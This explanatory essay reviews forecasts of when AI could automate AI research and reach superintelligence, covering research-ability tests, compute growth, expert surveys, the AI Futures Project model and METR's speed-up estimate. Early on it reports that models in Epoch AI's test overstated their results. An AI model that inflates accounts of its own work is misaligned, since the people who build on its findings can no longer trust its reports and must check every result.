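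AI models have had weak results on direct tests of research ability. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the two models that had not seen the human method achieved 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 2% (Claude Fable 5) of its gain. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence that they could invent one.

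The models' reports also overstated the results. That is a serious problem for an automated loop, because later research builds on earlier findings. If people have to check every result, their time limits the speed of the process.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had investigated but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally investigated the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to measure a success rate, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the agents fell short when experts judged the research as a whole, rather than in writing code or running experiments, which are the tasks companies can most easily train on.

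AI could still speed up research a lot despite these failures, because researchers can choose the questions themselves and make good use of agents to work on them. METR did not find that AI was doing Anthropic's most important research alone, and Anthropic said in April that the gains were concentrated in engineering rather than judgment.

Human judgment limits how much AI can speed up research. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For research to go twice as fast, AI would also have to speed up the work that people lead.

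By the same calculation, the speedup could be at most fourfold if AI led 75% of the work, and twentyfold if it led 95%. A company could therefore automate most of its research within a year or two and still be limited by the small share that needs human judgment. If AI learned that judgment too, only the supply of experiments and the difficulty of finding new ideas would limit the pace of development.

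### Chips, power and money

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity must eventually slow to match. In Greenblatt's formula, compute would then raise research speed by a factor of 1.51 a year instead of 1.71, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that these labs use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so a leading company can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share. New data centers also need electricity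 and land. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that producing chips much faster would take dramatic economic changes. If chips give 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, keeping up the present 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power would require spending to rise by two-thirds a year, to about $13 trillion in five years. Revenue could pay for part of this. Todd found that the revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. For now, companies also borrow heavily, and the Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that this adds to the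 risks in the financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). If lenders pulled back, companies would move towards the case of fixed compute, in which doubling the speed of research takes 3.5 times as much labor instead of twice as much.

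## How forecasters weigh obstacles against recent gains

A shortage of training text, work that nobody can grade, AI's lack of learning on the job and a limited supply of chips could each delay superintelligence, while AI's help with research could bring it sooner. To estimate the probability that it arrives within a decade, a forecaster has to judge how the obstacles depend on one another. Survey respondents can each make that judgment without stating it, but a forecaster who builds a model has to state it explicitly.

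### Three obstacles at 70% each

Suppose that superintelligence by 2036 requires developers to overcome three obstacles: scarce text, tasks without checkable answers, and the lack of continual learning. Suppose they have a 70% chance of overcoming each one in time. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of overcoming all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If a single cause decides all three, developers will overcome either all of them or none, and the chance is 70%.

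Faster AI research is the most plausible reason that developers would overcome the obstacles together. A company with thousands of capable automated researchers could work on better training data, better graders and continual learning at the same time. If research stays slow, all three problems are more likely to remain. For example, there might be a 50% chance that AI greatly speeds up research. Developers might have a 95% chance of overcoming each obstacle if it does, and a 45% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of overcoming each obstacle is still 70%, but the chance of overcoming all three is 47%, compared with 34% if the obstacles were independent.

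A forecaster can also leave an obstacle off the list, which makes the result too high. The last column adds a fourth obstacle, independent of the others and also 70% likely to be overcome.

| How the three obstacles are related | Chance of overcoming all three | With a forgotten fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 24% |
| Partly dependent on faster AI research | 47% | 33% |
| Decided by a single cause | 70% | 49% |

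In this example the two errors almost cancel. A forecaster who treats three related obstacles as independent and forgets a fourth gets 34%, when the right answer is 33%. Forecasters can't count on this happening, because they don't know how many obstacles they have forgotten.

Multiplying also assumes that developers must overcome every obstacle. If automated researchers can do their work without continual learning, as Patel now expects, its absence won't prevent them from speeding up research, and counting it as a separate obstacle makes the forecast too pessimistic.

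### Surveys of AI researchers

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task and when they could take over every occupation. The median date for occupations was 69 years later. One possible reason is that people think of different obstacles when they consider occupations. Someone who pictures a nurse's whole working day may notice difficulties they would miss if asked about "tasks".

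The answers also shift between surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median date for all tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the median for all occupations was 48 years earlier. Respondents gave a 10% chance of AI reaching the all-tasks milestone by 2027 and the all-occupations milestone by 2037. The all-tasks estimates assume that science continues undisrupted, so they leave out wars and bans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

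In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered a new round of the survey. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. The respondents must have expected some obstacle that was absent or easy to overcome, but a median date doesn't show which one.

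### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025 and asks them to explain their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts on this panel, known as LEAP, who include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

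LEAP first surveyed experts in the summer of 2025 and reported on November 10 that the average expert gave its "rapid" scenario for 2030 a 23% chance of being the one closest to reality. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* shortened this result, LEAP's best-known, to a 23% chance that the technology leaders' timeline would come true.

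LEAP had instead asked the experts to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute changed its wording after readers pointed out the difference. The institute now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match and 28% to choose the slow one.

The experts' 23% is a predicted share of votes, not a probability, so it can't be compared with a forecaster's 35% or 65%. An expert who is sure that exactly 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" sees no chance of a majority for it, while one who expects either a bare majority or no votes at all could give the same average and put the chance of a majority at almost 46%. The figure does show that the experts expected less than their industry's leaders did.

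A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), did ask for probabilities. Panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. This is a higher bar than matching an ordinary person but lower than beating the best.

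The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they eventually agree, the experts' median year for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The experts mostly cite obstacles outside the models. One panelist quoted by Gizmodo expected thousands or even millions of bottlenecks in the economy that will become visible only once AI has sped up everything around them. Another wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". These arguments about overlooked obstacles apply more to changing the economy than to building a system that could pass a test.

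### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project calculates its dates with a computer simulation. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Inputs.** The model projects the growth of computing power and research staff and combines them with better algorithms into effective compute. It then converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. **Coding.** It estimates when AI becomes an "Automated Coder", meaning that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
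3. **Research taste.** It estimates how quickly AI's judgment about experiments improves, until it reaches the standard of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
4. **Feedback.** Better coding and taste speed up research, which raises effective compute faster. Since August 2026 the model has also included the time needed to train a new model before an improvement takes effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.
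5. **Uncertainty.** The group runs the simulation many times with different plausible settings. If SAR arrives by a certain date in 30% of the runs, the model's probability for that date is 30%.

For the second step, the forecasters most trust a measure called uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, gives a simple extrapolation based on the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. He put the current uplift at 2, set 20 as the threshold for an Automated Coder, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

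The forecast depends heavily on the starting uplift. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value. From there, the gain above 1 would have to double 8.9 times to grow from 0.04 to 19, which would delay the milestone to the spring of 2030. With a starting uplift of 2 but a doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the milestone would arrive in November 2027.

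The group also extrapolates from time horizons and from revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but he chose the settings for all three, so it may partly reflect his general view.

A trend reflects the obstacles that have slowed it so far, but not those that become serious only later. If models now waste programmers' time by misjudging their own work, that already lowers measured uplift. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, worried that models' reasoning habits and willingness to do what people want might become a bottleneck later. If these improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill is of little use without them, the uplift trend would eventually slow.

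The model also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, who leads much of this work, guessed that modeling data separately would push the forecast somewhat later, at least if synthetic text can't fully replace human text.

Forecasters adjust the model's results by hand. Lifland moved his dates later because of data and possible mistakes in the model. An earlier version had given December 2028 for a similar coding milestone, and he later thought his own guess of 2030 was better. Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to account for unknown obstacles. These adjustments are rough, but without them the forecasts would give zero probability to any obstacle the model omits.

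### How METR's figures became a 1.7-fold speed-up

Forecasters' timelines shortened throughout 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons had grown faster than expected. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, still gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

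They calculated that AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. METR had put the total speed-up at 1.9 and AI's share of the increase at about 80%. 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which gives a pace of 1.72. Dividing the credit on a logarithmic scale gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7.

METR's uncertainty matters much more. Its range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up gives a range of 1.24 to 2.6 with the same 80% share. The public also has far less evidence for the 80% than for the 1.9, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes.

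When the group reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in its model, progress reached 1.7 times the old pace in about April 2027. On METR's figures, progress actually reached that pace five months earlier than in the scenario, which many people had considered extreme. Even the model's most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November 2026.

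A result this unlikely can mean that the model was wrong or that the estimate is too high. Suppose a study like METR's would report such a large speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance beforehand should now give it 25%. Someone who distrusted the model and started at 20% should now be at 67%. The group's confident shift makes sense only if its members already suspected that their model was too conservative or think METR is very unlikely to be wrong.

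Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
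| Extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date comes from discarding every simulation that doesn't match METR's result. Hardly any of the original runs had predicted such a speed-up, so the date depends on the model's most extreme settings. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. The group tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods are therefore at least as informative, and they give dates for SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028.

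Most of these methods forecast progress only as far as SAR. The group's 35–65% range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 also depends on how quickly automated researchers could extend AI's abilities to all other desk work.

Tom Davidson, who studies such feedback loops at the research group Forethought, separates two conclusions that people often draw from METR's study. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he finds strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He divides the loop into three stages:

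- **From better models to more research labor.** A moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labor, so this stage looks much stronger than he had thought.
- **From more labor to more research.** Anthropic gained roughly a twofold speed-up without running into a shortage of chips. This rules out the most pessimistic views of that obstacle, but chips could still become the limit later.
- **From more research to better models.** Progress also became easier for reasons unrelated to AI's help, such as the success of reinforcement learning, so this stage may be stronger too.

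Davidson adds that someone who doubts AI's role in the first stage should put more weight on the third, because something must explain the faster progress. But the gains from a new method such as reinforcement learning may not be repeatable, in which case they are weak evidence of how productive the next doubling of research would be.

### How earlier forecasts did

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. A forecast that events they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

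| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
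| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (superforecasters, 2022) | 2035 | July 2025 |

Todd had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread S-shaped curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

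Not all of his forecasts were too low. He expected the leading companies' revenue to reach a rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about AI repairing software faults (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too pessimistic about cybersecurity tasks (62%, against 82%). They expected the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

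In the same survey, a one-year record revealed little about long-range judgment. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Knowledge of the field doesn't clearly improve accuracy either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall on 38 questions asked in 2022.

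*AI 2027* can be graded in more detail because it made numerical predictions on many measures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By August, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the figure at 70–90%.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that AI would score 85% on repairing software faults by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 the largest AI company was earning at a yearly rate of about $65 billion, far above the predicted $38 billion. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and public concern about AI had grown much less than predicted.

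Two of the scenario's own authors assigned these grades and chose how to average the measures. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centers. The speed-up of AI research, which the whole scenario depends on, was only 17% of the prediction. One author replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

Nine months after that grade, the group judged the AI-driven speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this reversal may come from the change in measurement, since the two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing and the second relies on METR's new evidence. If the whole reversal is real, AI's contribution to research grew extremely fast in 2026.

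### Whether past underestimates justify shorter forecasts

Forecasts that mostly underestimate progress suggest a faulty method, and correcting it should move the predicted dates earlier. LEAP's experts are the clearest case. In the spring of 2026, their median forecast for the longest time horizon AI would reach at 80% reliability by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, which may also be too late.

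But a forecaster should make the correction only once. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterward. If he now subtracted more years from his forecast because of his errors in early 2025, he would be correcting for them twice. Mowshowitz thinks many people who shortened their forecasts after METR's study were making up for updates they should have made months earlier.

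The misses are also less independent than they look in a long list. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problem all involve mathematics or programming, where programs can check the answers. Forecasters could have missed all three because they underestimated reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports this reading. Its author now thinks time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, after expecting them to be about four times as long. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, time horizons seem to be a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. That gap is far smaller than the 33-fold one Naam found, and it doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

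Past underestimates of AI progress are a good reason to expect faster progress in mathematics, programming and probably the engineering side of AI research. They are much weaker evidence about management, original research questions or learning a job over several years. They can still justify a shorter forecast for superintelligence if automated research then solves those problems.

### Forecasters' views in late 2026

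Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gives one of the highest probabilities of superintelligence arriving soon. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He notes that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can dramatically change when it reaches a given point.

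Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is more skeptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

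| Forecaster | Milestone | Probability or median |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | About 33% by November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
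| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo said their probabilities are not hugely different. A 20% chance within about two years is high compared with most surveys. According to Epoch AI, Erdil's dates are later partly because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to how close AI is to doing all human work. He can therefore expect scores to rise rapidly and still put full automation many years away.

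LEAP's experts forecast a later date still, but they answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's study. Their definition also requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and agreement among most panelists, and each requirement could add time. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but hardly two decades of it.

Other skeptics argue from experience. One reader of Patel's essay on automated research, who uses AI daily at work, wrote that he saw nothing like the progress it described. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive. Both men may be right, since a tool can be frustrating in an ordinary office but very useful at a company that builds AI, where tasks are easier to measure. Lambert's objection, that faster engineering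 won't change the basic nature of the models, is harder to answer with present evidence.

### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The shortest timelines assume that nobody deliberately slows development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if companies developed AI as fast as technically possible. Christiano's one-in-three estimate has a similar condition. LEAP forecasts what will actually happen, so its dates should already account for the chance of a pause.

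For example, the middle of the range for TED-AI before 2028 is 50%. If there is a 30% chance that governments or companies halt frontier development until then, the probability falls to 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

Slowing progress without halting it would push back short forecasts by months and long ones by years. The forecast date for SAR, July 2027, is eight months after the group's November update. If companies halved the pace of progress from the time of that update, SAR would arrive in March 2028. The same slowdown would move Erdil's median for full automation from 2040 into the 2050s. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months if it applied to each of three models on the way to superintelligence.

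A complete pause might delay the milestone by less than the length of the pause. Suppose companies stopped for a year but kept buying chips, and resumed with 2.5 times as much computing power for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, research on algorithms would then go about 1.5 times as fast, and eight months of remaining work would take a little over five. The one-year pause would therefore delay the milestone by about nine months. Limiting the supply of chips during the pause would prevent this speedup.
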